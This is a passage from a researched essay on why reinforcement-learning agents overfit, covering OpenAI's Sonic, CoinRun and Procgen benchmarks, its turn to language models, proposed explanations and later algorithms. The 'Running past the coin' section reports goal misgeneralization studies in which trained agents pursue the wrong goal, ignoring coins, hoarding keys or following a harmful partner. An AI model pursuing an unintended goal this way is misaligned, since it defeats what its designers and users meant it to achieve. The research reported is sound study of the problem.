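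His reason has to do with how each method works out which way to change the weights. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, so the network can compare its output with that answer directly. An RL agent has no right answers. It has to try things and estimate two averages from the results: how well its policy does across all the situations it may start in, and how much the outcome depends on the actions it happened to choose. Jang's estimate, which he calls hand-wavy, is that RL needs more episodes than supervised learning by a factor of roughly

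H(s₀) × H(a)

where H(s₀) is the entropy, or variety, of the starting situations and H(a) is the entropy of the actions.

Measuring a success rate shows how quickly the cost mounts. If a robot succeeds at a task with probability p, the standard error of the rate measured over n attempts is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the true rate p is one half, 2,500 attempts give a standard error of one percentage point, so the measured rate will usually be within two points of p. Evaluating one policy on one task takes that many attempts, and Jang had in mind a robot with millions of tasks. He adds that the team behind OpenAI's Dota 2 agents needed millions of examples in each update to keep the noise acceptable.

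The benchmarks showed that agents need variety to generalize, but if Jang is right, variety also makes each RL update noisier. Procgen offers some support, since Cobbe and colleagues suspected that its varied levels made Rainbow's updates so erratic. But PPO's training scores rose with larger sets of Procgen levels, which is evidence against his account. Practice on easy levels seems to have helped with hard ones, an effect Jang's estimate leaves out.

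Language models need at least as many examples as game agents, and they train on vastly more text than anyone could read. Their advantage is that people have already written the text, so nobody has to program a generator or build the examples one environment at a time. Schulman's impression in 2022 was that pretrained models generalize "surprisingly well", at least from the viewpoint of people who remembered when researchers trained everything from scratch and the results were "very fragile". For example, he said, OpenAI's model would often follow an instruction in a fairly rare language reasonably well, although its training in following instructions had included nothing in that language.

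It was harder to measure how well such models generalized. In CoinRun, a researcher can be almost certain that a test level is new, because a seed identifies it. With data from the internet, this is much less certain. One of Jang's examples was a picture by DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, of a baby panda in headphones looking at its reflection, and he wrote that the training data contained no such images "(I think)". Nor had anyone tested a language model and a game agent on the same new tasks under the same conditions. Still, people could ask GPT-3 to do so many more things than a single arcade game involves that the lack of an exact comparison hardly affects the general point.

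A more substantial limit is that text contains few records of some kinds of activity. Schulman observed that the web is full of essays and conversations but has little data showing how someone carries out a task over many steps. So before WebGPT, he said, it was not obvious that a language model could work as an agent at all. Even less data was available for training robots.

The case for text is compatible with building agents and with some uses of RL. Jang wanted to train networks on records of many policies, good and bad, each with a description or a score, and then ask for the behaviour of a good one. Schulman still regarded RL as an "almost essential" part of building general intelligence, because it can optimize an agent's behaviour for a particular objective and pretraining cannot. The argument is strongest against training a generalist by RL alone, from random weights, in hand-built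 environments. The benchmarks provided the evidence that such an agent would need a great deal of variety in its training, though they measured this only within single games.

### The order of events

OpenAI moved most of its effort from games to language in these years, but the dates rule out a simple account in which the benchmarks caused the shift.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2018 | OpenAI presents GPT, its first pretrained language model of the series |
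| 22 June 2018 | Results of the Retro Contest |
| December 2018 | CoinRun |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 |
| April 2019 | OpenAI's agents defeat the world champions at Dota 2 |
| 3 December 2019 | Procgen |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 |
| October 2020 | OpenAI stops its robotics research, which becomes public in mid-2021 |

GPT appeared eleven days before the contest results and half a year before CoinRun, so neither can have prompted OpenAI to begin work on language models. GPT-2 followed CoinRun by only about two months. The benchmarks could at most have influenced how OpenAI later divided its people and computers between reinforcement learning and language models, especially in the period between the releases of Procgen and GPT-3.

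OpenAI's statements about Procgen are the clearest signs that the discouraging benchmark results changed how its researchers saw their field. When it released Procgen, OpenAI recalled that during the Retro Contest its agents had "continually failed to generalize" from the limited training data, and that CoinRun had made the struggle even clearer. Cobbe and colleagues ended the Procgen paper by calling generalization across environments one of the greatest challenges in RL.

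But nothing in the Procgen announcement suggests that OpenAI's RL team was about to give up this work. Ten months after GPT-2, the team was hiring, using Procgen as its standard research platform, and hoping to design "more capable and efficient agents" with it. After the Sonic contest, OpenAI had called that benchmark a good problem for other researchers to "double down on", although the best score was less than half of the theoretical maximum. In September 2020, after the release of GPT-3, Cobbe, Schulman and two colleagues published a new RL algorithm, Phasic Policy Gradient, which they tested on Procgen.

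The researchers' later careers also suggest a change of subject more than a loss of faith in RL. Karl Cobbe, Christopher Hesse, Jacob Hilton and Schulman, the four people who wrote the Procgen paper, also co-wrote the WebGPT paper, according to the reference list for Schulman's TalkRL interview. They went from training agents on arcade games to training a language model with human feedback. Schulman led the RL team at OpenAI that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, Berkeley.

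### What OpenAI's researchers have said

Schulman's account matters most because he worked on both the benchmarks and the language models. When TalkRL's host asked how he came to choose RL from human feedback, he said he was "blown away by how smart" GPT-3 was and realized that the next task was to make language models useful. He said he was still interested in RL, but that solving RL benchmarks "isn't the end of the story" because it is hard to find a reward for real tasks. He did not mention overfitting. His remark about fragile systems came much later in the conversation, in reply to a question about generalization, and was about the earlier days of machine learning in general.

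The robotics team's story is similar. Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, announced its end on a podcast, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021) reported his reasons. He said that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that robotics had too little. The team had expected to go very far with RL and self-generated data, but he now believed that pretraining gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". His comparison is close to the one in the five-premise argument, between experience that an agent must produce for itself and data that already exists, though his figure was not a measurement. Zaremba also said that a company devoted to robotics would probably have continued, so he did not regard the approach as a dead end.

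OpenAI described the decision to VentureBeat as a move within RL, saying that approaches such as RL from human feedback led to faster progress "in our reinforcement learning research". VentureBeat suspected that money also played a part, because robotics is expensive and language models were easier to sell.

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the same explanation as Zaremba. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that OpenAI had been right to leave robotics because there was "so little data". He said even a hundred robots, already a giant operation, would not have produced enough. In his view, most progress came from combining data with computing power, so robotics had no way forward at the time. This explanation for physical robots does not apply directly to games, where a simulator can supply as much experience as the available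 computing power can process.

In 2025, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Cheeky Pint, a podcast by the Stripe co-founder John Collison, that OpenAI first saw the benefits of scale in its Dota 2 project. The project began on 16 processor cores, and it seemed to him that every week the team had doubled the number and the agent had become twice as good. By his account, RL in a single game helped convince OpenAI that larger systems would keep improving, and this belief then shaped its language models.

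Brockman also described a failure that resembles those in the benchmarks. At a tournament, an early version of the Dota 2 agent lost a game to a professional who used an item the agent had not encountered in training. The team stayed up all night to add the item and retrain the agent. Brockman drew no lesson about generalization from this. The fix was a good solution for a single game with a known list of items, but a generalist agent could not rely on people to add whatever was missing.

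He attributed OpenAI's direction after GPT-3 to its need for a product so that it could keep raising money. The company decided to sell access to the model because no single application stood out. Brockman recalled a board member telling him in 2018 that general intelligence did not seem close, because if it were, AI would already be producing enormous economic value. He thought the criticism fair at the time, and an agent that could play new levels of a Procgen game such as StarPilot would not have produced that kind of value.

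No similar account from Cobbe or Hilton is known, nor is any document in which OpenAI gives the Sonic, CoinRun or Procgen results as a reason for its turn to language models. Insiders agree on other causes: the quality of GPT-3, the supply of data, the difficulty of defining rewards and the need for revenue. Most of them spoke years later, when language models had clearly succeeded, and may have forgotten doubts and hopes that mattered earlier. The benchmarks plausibly made Schulman and his colleagues readier to move once GPT-3 offered an alternative, but the evidence does not support a larger role.

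### Karpathy's account of the games period

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe's web tasks, has been more critical of the early work on games. In October 2025, he told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the field's years of RL on games were "a misstep" that early OpenAI shared. He said he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence. He had chosen web pages because he wanted something more like an accountant, a system that does useful work in the real digital world.

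Karpathy thinks his own project failed too, but for a different reason than the benchmarks would suggest. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random on a web page almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from, however much computing power it uses. In his view, the agent lacked the "power of representation" that a network gets from pretraining. Developers now build agents that use computers on top of language models, which he believes had to come first.

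This is a different fault from overfitting to levels. With too little reward, an agent fails in training, whereas the CoinRun agents trained on few levels mastered those levels but often failed on new ones. Procgen does have an example of Karpathy's problem in the eight difficult levels where PPO earned no reward when trained on each alone. Pretraining might help with both faults. A network that could already recognize ledges and enemies would rely less on luck to discover them, and less on backgrounds to tell levels apart. But Karpathy did not make this connection, and he could not have observed OpenAI's reaction to the benchmarks from inside, because he had left for Tesla in 2017.

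Patel asked Karpathy about the opposing view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, who holds that an intelligent system should make sense of the world from scratch, as animals do. Karpathy replied that animals do not start from scratch. A zebra runs within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. He described pretraining as a "crappy" but practical substitute for evolution that gives a network a starting point for RL. Patel objected that a human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution must pass on mainly a way of learning rather than the knowledge that pretraining provides.

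Karpathy answered that pretraining does both. A network that learns to predict text picks up facts and also develops general procedures for solving problems, including the ability to learn from examples in its input. He suspects that the facts may even get in the way, since language models do poorly on tasks far from what is on the internet. He would like to remove some of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". In his view, then, pretraining had not fully solved the generalization problem that OpenAI's researchers had studied with games.

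## Why agents overfit: explanations proposed from 2019 onward

OpenAI's three benchmarks showed how badly agents overfit, but not what the agents had learned instead of a game's general rules. From 2019, researchers investigated this by examining the networks and altering the games. They proposed four main explanations, more than one of which may apply to the same agent. Only one, a theory about uncertainty, holds that RL is at a disadvantage compared with supervised learning. The other three would apply to any learner trained on so few examples, or such similar ones. This distinction matters for the case against generalist RL agents because more varied data could make up for a shortage of examples, while a flaw in RL itself would require different methods.

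### Score displays and passing clouds

Bertran and colleagues had proved that an agent can gain reward on its training levels by recognizing them. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues looked for the clues that agents use. They trained agents on the 47 training levels of the Sonic benchmark until the average return reached 5,000. They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

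The clock and the background cannot help or hurt Sonic, but both indicate how far he has got. An agent that plays a level the same way each time reaches the same ledge at about the same time, so it can use the clock to decide when to jump. The background also indicates Sonic's progress because it scrolls backwards as he runs forwards.

Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a return of 5,000 on the training levels, about what OpenAI's joint PPO had averaged there with the whole screen. They also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average return on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN, where separate runs typically differed by about 40. The scoreboard therefore hurt generalization somewhat, but covering it raised the poor test scores by only about 10 percent, so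 most of the failure had other causes.

To study irrelevant cues on their own, Song and colleagues built artificial tasks in which the rules never change and only the picture does. What the agent observes in level θ is

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the true state of the game, f produces the part of the picture that means the same in every level, g_θ produces a part that differs from level to level, and h combines the two. With a single training level, an agent earns the same return whether it reads the state from f, g_θ or any mixture of the two. The reward therefore doesn't favour a policy that relies on f alone, although only such a policy will work in a new level. Song and colleagues proved that, in a simple one-step control task, ordinary training from random weights must leave some reliance on g_θ. In a longer version of the task, the generalization gap grew roughly with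 the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

These tasks also suggest why larger networks had generalized better in CoinRun. Song and colleagues gave networks only the g_θ part, so the networks could do well only by memorizing each level. Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels of one such task but not 50. IMPALA-CNN could memorize two but not five, and a larger version could not memorize even two. The networks that generalized best in CoinRun were thus the worst at memorizing. The researchers attribute this to implicit regularization, a tendency of training in some deep networks to settle on simpler solutions even though no term in the loss favors them. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite in their mazes, where larger image-processing networks memorized more, so the effect depends on the task or the network's design.

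However, a better network could not make up for a very small training set. Song and colleagues trained sixteen networks, most designed to classify photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. All of them scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but on new levels the best scored 6.5 and the worst 2.5.

### The image-guessing game

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that an agent trained on few levels faces a problem that those levels do not contain. Their first example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters to feed them. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In its training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map earns more reward and the robot stops looking through windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it misreads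 more than 5 percent of new maps, it would have done better to keep looking through windows.

The map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden from the robot in the usual sense. But the robot doesn't have enough experience to read an unfamiliar map reliably. Training doesn't teach it to allow for misreading a map, because it never misreads the training maps.

Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into an experiment with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. A correct guess earns 0 points and ends the episode.

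A small example, worked by hand, shows what is at stake. Suppose a new picture leaves the agent 64 percent sure that it shows a shirt, with 16 percent for a T-shirt, 16 percent for a coat and 4 percent for a pullover. If the agent always gives its most likely answer, it is right at once 64 percent of the time and wrong 20 times in a row otherwise, so the expected number of wrong guesses is

0.36 × 20 = 7.2

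An agent that works by elimination tries the shirt first, then the T-shirt, the coat and the pullover. Its expected number of wrong guesses is

0 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.6

Elimination requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. An agent without memory has to choose in the same way every time, and the best it can do is to choose at random with suitable probabilities. If it picks category y with probability π(y), and y is the right answer, it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average before it gets there. With p(y) for the agent's belief in each category, the quantity to minimize is

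Σ p(y) × (1/π(y) − 1)

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one category to another must make no difference. That requires p(y)/π(y)² to be the same for every category, so π(y) must be proportional to the square root of p(y). The square roots here are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. Dividing each by 1.8 shows that the agent should guess "shirt" 44 percent of the time, "T-shirt" and "coat" 22 percent each, and "pullover" 11 percent.

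| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 7.2 |
| One of the four at random every time | 3.0 |
| Square-root rule | 2.2 |
| "Shirt" first, then one of the four at random | 1.4 |
| Elimination | 0.6 |

An agent that has memorized a training picture is certain of its category. Its first guess is then correct whether it always gives the likeliest answer, uses elimination or follows the square-root rule, so all three strategies earn the same reward. In the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. It learned to give one fixed answer to each picture, and on new pictures it repeated its mistakes until time ran out. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that used elimination, did equally well in training and better in the test.

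The general version of this idea is the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. It is "epistemic" when the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. Each episode of this imaginary task takes place in a world drawn from all those that fit what the agent saw in training, and the agent is not told which one. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy's average return in this task equals its expected return in the test, provided the agent started with reasonable beliefs about which worlds are likely.

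The best policy under such uncertainty may not be the best policy in any of the possible worlds. Suppose one action earns 1 point in world A and loses 2 in world B, a second action does the reverse, and doing nothing earns 0. An agent that knew which world it was in could earn a point each time. At even odds, either action loses half a point on average. An agent without memory should therefore do nothing, a choice that combining the best policies for the two worlds would never produce.

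The theory may explain why random actions and a higher entropy bonus had been the most effective remedies in CoinRun, since randomness can keep an agent from repeating a mistake. But Ghosh and colleagues also proved that adding randomness everywhere can fail badly. An agent should act decisively in a maze like those it knows and explore more freely in one it finds confusing, while a general bonus for randomness encourages exploration in both.

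They tested the idea in Procgen with an algorithm called LEEP, which trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalizes differences between them. The final policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not.

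A combination of four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did, so part of LEEP's gain comes from combining several networks. LEEP also has no memory, so it cannot rule out options it has already tried. The Procgen results therefore support the advice to hedge, but they do not test the advice to gather information or show how much of the overfitting comes from this kind of uncertainty.

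### What networks learn from 100 levels and from 100,000

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause of overfitting in the features that a network learns to detect. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the original CoinRun for about 2 billion timesteps, until it failed in only about one level in 200. Like other PPO networks, theirs outputs both a policy and an estimate of future reward, which in CoinRun amounts to the agent's chance of reaching the coin. The researchers traced which image patterns raised or lowered this estimate. In the third of the network's five layers, they found features that responded to recognizable things such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

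The researchers edited the network's weights by hand and confirmed that it used these features. After they suppressed the buzzsaw feature, the agent died on a buzzsaw in 12.76 percent of levels, up from 0.37 percent, while deaths from enemies hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible, the figure was higher still, at 32 percent, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

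An agent trained on only 100 levels, however, had an estimate of success that rose smoothly throughout a level, which suggests that the agent had memorized how long the level lasted. Its features also responded to irrelevant objects in the background. Hilton and colleagues then trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers looked at eight features from each network and judged how often the features made sense. The table gives averages.

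| Training levels | Training levels completed (%) | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 20 |
| 300 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 84 |

Hilton and colleagues proposed a diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training levels are varied enough in the relevant respect. A network that can perform well by memorizing a few hundred scenes doesn't need to learn to recognize enemies in general. CoinRun's generator rearranges objects but draws them from a small stock of pictures. Consistent with the hypothesis, the researchers found interpretable features for whole objects, while the earliest layers seemed mostly to have memorized particular colour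 combinations.

The hypothesis would explain why test scores depend so heavily on the number of levels, but the evidence for it is thin, and the researchers themselves called it "highly unproven". The two judges disagreed widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 53 percent of the features as interpretable and the other rated 9 percent. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the test score rose by 11 points with no gain in interpretability, so agents can generalize somewhat better without features that people understand. When the researchers added variety at the lowest level by generating new pictures for the objects, one of their methods for visualizing features worked no better than before.

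### Running past the coin

CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99 percent of new ones, but this did not establish that they had learned to seek the coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version for 200 million timesteps, then tested them in levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agents jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when they happened to run into it.

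A later version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned reward in training. Hilton and colleagues' published agent also does this in these altered levels, although its network has a feature that responds to coins.

The original CoinRun test could not have shown whether an agent had learned to get the coin or to run to the end of the level, because the coin always lies at the far right in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, as it does in Procgen. Either strategy earns the full reward on both training levels and new ones, so its generalization gap is zero however many levels the agent trains on.

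Koch and colleagues found that the agent's two outputs had learned different things: its estimate of future reward had come to depend on the wall at the end of the level, while its policy was simply to move right. Across 950 images, the estimate rose near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall permeable. The estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but in all 114 cases in which the agent got that far, it ran through and kept going.

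They produced similar failures in other games. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In an adapted version of Heist, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them, far more than they could use. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in their inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

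A fairly small change in training corrected the CoinRun agents. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of training levels. At 2 percent, which would be about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, agents ran past the coin to the end only about a third as often as at 0 percent. Higher percentages reduced this further, but agents also died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a site by DeepMind researchers, shows videos of an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then went for the coin wherever it was. The site gives no success rates, but the result suggests that the coin need not appear everywhere in training, so long as its position differs from the end of the level.

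Koch and colleagues did not test any share between 0 and 2 percent for levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares from 0.001 to 10 percent in three maze games of their own. Agents trained with ordinary PPO learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 percent in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third. The program generated new levels throughout training, so the agents had plenty of levels but too few that separated the two goals.

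Rare levels that separate the two goals may not be enough to correct an agent that pursues the wrong one. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 1 and a share α of the levels separates the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. If α is 1 percent, its average return is at least 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may never correct it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let the training program choose levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent actually gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret only in levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the program gives it more of those levels. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1 percent of levels were informative, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. The strongest version worked in all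 three games at every nonzero share they tried. But it relied on a solver to calculate the best possible return for each level, and few real tasks have such a solver. When the program had to estimate that return from past play, one version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

Which wrong goal an agent learns depends partly on the features its network learns most easily. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always chose the star, so it had learned to follow the colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. Crosses were the most influential shape and black was the least influential colour. These results suggest that whether an agent favours colour or shape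 depends on the particular objects and network.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find either one object or two different ones in succession, then had each agent choose within 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. The choices were surprisingly orderly. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of training could change what an agent pursued.

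From such patterns, Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model also worked for kinds of training they had not used to fit it. This suggests that designers could anticipate goal misgeneralization, at least in small mazes with a dozen or so kinds of object.

### How much of the blame belongs to RL

Irrelevant cues, lack of variety and wrong goals all have close counterparts in supervised learning. Koch and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that has seen cows only in Alpine pastures and fails to recognize one on a beach. It learned to rely on grass for much the same reason that Sonic agents relied on the clock and CoinRun agents on the direction of travel. In each case, more than one rule fit the training data, and the data did not show which one the designers intended.

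A person would probably guess that the coin is the goal in CoinRun, but only by using knowledge from outside the game. In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, people assumed that objects that stood out were worth visiting. An agent that starts from random weights has no such assumption. This is a weakness of training from scratch more than of RL, since a network trained from scratch by supervised learning would face the same ambiguity.

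A classifier that misidentifies a cow gives one wrong answer, whereas an RL agent with the wrong goal may use all its skill to pursue it. In another experiment on the *Goal Misgeneralization* site, an agent learned to visit a series of places in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that chose the worst possible order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than random play. The agent could observe its penalties and could in principle have worked out that something was wrong.

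Of the four arguments, only the one by Ghosh and colleagues is specific to RL. If the agent in their guessing game had a single guess, the best policy would be to name the most likely category, as an ordinary classifier does. Hedging and ruling out wrong answers help only when the agent acts repeatedly and can learn from the results. Even so, the problem comes more from maximizing return on levels the agent already knows than from trial and error. A network trained to imitate perfect play on the same levels would presumably do no better, because perfect play never includes recovering from a wrong guess. Researchers have also suspected that in methods such as PPO, learning to estimate future reward interferes with learning the policy.

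Training on more levels would help with some of these problems but not others. A zookeeper that has trained in enough zoos can read almost any map, and a CoinRun network trained on 10,000 levels mostly responds to real objects instead of the background. But agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place did not learn to look for the coin. They largely did learn to when it was moved in a small fraction of the levels.

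## Algorithms that narrowed the gap, 2019–2026

OpenAI's generalization tests mainly used PPO with settings from 2018 and 2019, so some of the overfitting may be due to that algorithm rather than to RL in general. A better algorithm can raise an agent's score on new levels by improving sample efficiency, meaning that the agent learns more from the same number of timesteps, which also raises its scores on the training levels. It can also help the agent transfer more of what it learned to new levels. Only this second improvement is a gain in generalization, and published scores often mix the two.

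### Nineteen floors of the Obstacle Tower

In February 2019, two months after CoinRun appeared, the game-software company Unity opened a contest with a harder game. The player climbs a three-dimensional tower of up to 100 floors, finding keys, opening doors and pushing boxes into place. *Obstacle Tower* (2019) describes the Retro Contest and CoinRun as too limited because both are two-dimensional and need only simple navigation. Entrants could train on 100 towers, and Unity tested their agents on five others from the same generator.

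Unity (2019) announced the winners on 7 August. Alex Nichol, the Sonic paper's first author, came first with an average of 19.4 floors. He had left OpenAI by then. Unity's own agents, trained with two of the best algorithms of the time, had averaged just over 3 floors, and people with no experience of video games averaged 15. Unity compared Nichol's result to that of experienced players, although the third-placed entrant, who had played the game a lot, put human performance at around floor 30.

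Nichol first trained a classifier to recognize objects such as boxes and doors, and used it to give the agent a record of which ones it had seen in the last 50 timesteps. He then trained a network to imitate recordings of people playing. Finally, he fine-tuned that network with a version of PPO that replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. His agent therefore explored by trying variations on what a person might do, whereas an agent starting from random weights has to find its first key by luck.

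The contest did not compare Nichol's method with and without the demonstrations, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to his result. He also tried to evolve a policy from scratch, without success. The third- and fourth-placed entrants used human play as well, but the runners-up, a team from a Barcelona laboratory, averaged 16 floors without it, using PPO, a reshaped reward and 10 billion timesteps of training. They used a penalty like Nichol's on the first floors and dropped it higher up. Two other entries reached 10 floors with no human recordings in their final method. Better RL alone could evidently get well beyond 3 floors, but the best score came from an agent that also learned from human demonstrations.

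The same set of rules generated all the towers. Unity had also tested its own agents on towers with an unfamiliar visual theme, but they failed so badly that Unity left this test out of the contest.

### The NeurIPS competition of 2020

The Procgen competition at NeurIPS compared many algorithms under the same limits. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people registered and ten teams reached the final. Teams submitted training programs rather than trained agents, and the organizers ran each program on the sixteen public games and four hidden ones, called Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. The hidden games made it harder to tune a program to particular games, but they did not test transfer between games, because each program trained a new agent for every game.

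Each agent had 8 million timesteps and two hours on one graphics processor. It trained on 200 levels in the generalization track and on unlimited levels in the sample-efficiency track. The organizers then tested it on 1,000 random levels. They repeated this three times and kept each team's best average, which slightly inflates the scores. The table gives the mean normalized return for some finalists and the organizers' baseline, which reproduced OpenAI's 2019 version of PPO.

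| Team | Algorithm it built on | 200 training levels | Unlimited levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 | 0.160 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 | 0.141 |
| Gamma | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.490 | 0.723 | 0.233 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 | 0.290 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 | 0.322 |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 | 0.169 |

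The winning team, TRI, tripled the baseline's score in the generalization track, where agents trained on 200 levels. It beat the baseline by 0.41 there and by 0.40 in the sample efficiency track, where overfitting to levels is practically impossible, so nearly all of its lead in generalization could have come from learning faster. That is still an achievement, because the score of an agent that has learned more on its 200 levels can fall further on new ones, and TRI's fell no more than the baseline's. The score of Schapke's agent fell more than the baseline's, and he came second in sample efficiency but eighth in generalization.

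MSRL's result is the most informative about the algorithms of 2019 because the team kept PPO unchanged. It came second in generalization by using a larger network, L2 regularization and an extensive search for good settings. Its lead over the baseline was about four fifths of the winner's. Much of the baseline's weakness therefore came from its settings, at least in runs this short, which are a third as long as the standard runs at Procgen's easy difficulty. Almost every finalist tuned its settings heavily, and Mohanty and colleagues describe the work as dull and time-consuming.

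Whether other remedies worked depended on the rest of the program. TRI found that randomly shifting the images during part of training helped, while MSRL saw no benefit from image augmentation, dropout or batch normalization. Gamma's agents got stuck when they always took the most probable action and died too early when they sampled actions from the policy's unmodified probabilities. The team kept sampling but made the probable actions even more probable, and scores rose in every game.

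All ten finalists scored lower with 200 levels than with an unlimited supply.

### Two jobs for one network

PPO usually computes the policy and the value, an estimate of future reward, using the same image-processing layers. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this sharing is one cause of overfitting.

They use two levels of Ninja as an example. Both open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, one against a black background and the other against a blue one. The right thing to do is the same in both, namely to move right. But a PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 timesteps and the blue one in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the values at the start are about

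10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51

On the first screen, nothing that matters for play shows which level is longer. To predict both values correctly, the network has to identify the level, which it can do from the background alone. Training it to predict values accurately therefore teaches its shared layers to detect backgrounds. The policy uses the same layers and can come to depend on those features too. It may then choose the wrong actions on a new level whose background the network has not seen or has learned to associate with something else.

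Raileanu and Fergus found that in one Ninja level, the value estimated by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line from start to finish, as though the estimate were based on the number of timesteps remaining. OpenAI's researchers had seen the same pattern in a CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. In Plunder and Maze, agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but played new levels better.

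That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because more training levels would make values harder to memorize and improve play on new levels even if neither affected the other. Changing the algorithm is a better test.

### Separating the policy from the value

When OpenAI's researchers tried the obvious remedy, training PPO with separate networks for the policy and the value function, agents made no visible progress in many Procgen games. The policy's training signal is sparse and noisy because it depends on which actions happened to turn out well. Predicting the value gives a shared network a steadier signal for learning what is on the screen.

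Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, kept that benefit by alternating between two phases. In the policy phase, separate networks learn the policy and the value with PPO's usual method. After 32 rounds, the auxiliary phase begins. The policy network, which has a spare output for the purpose, now learns to predict the returns from all 32 rounds, while a penalty keeps its choice of actions as it was:

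loss = error in predicted returns + β × change in the policy

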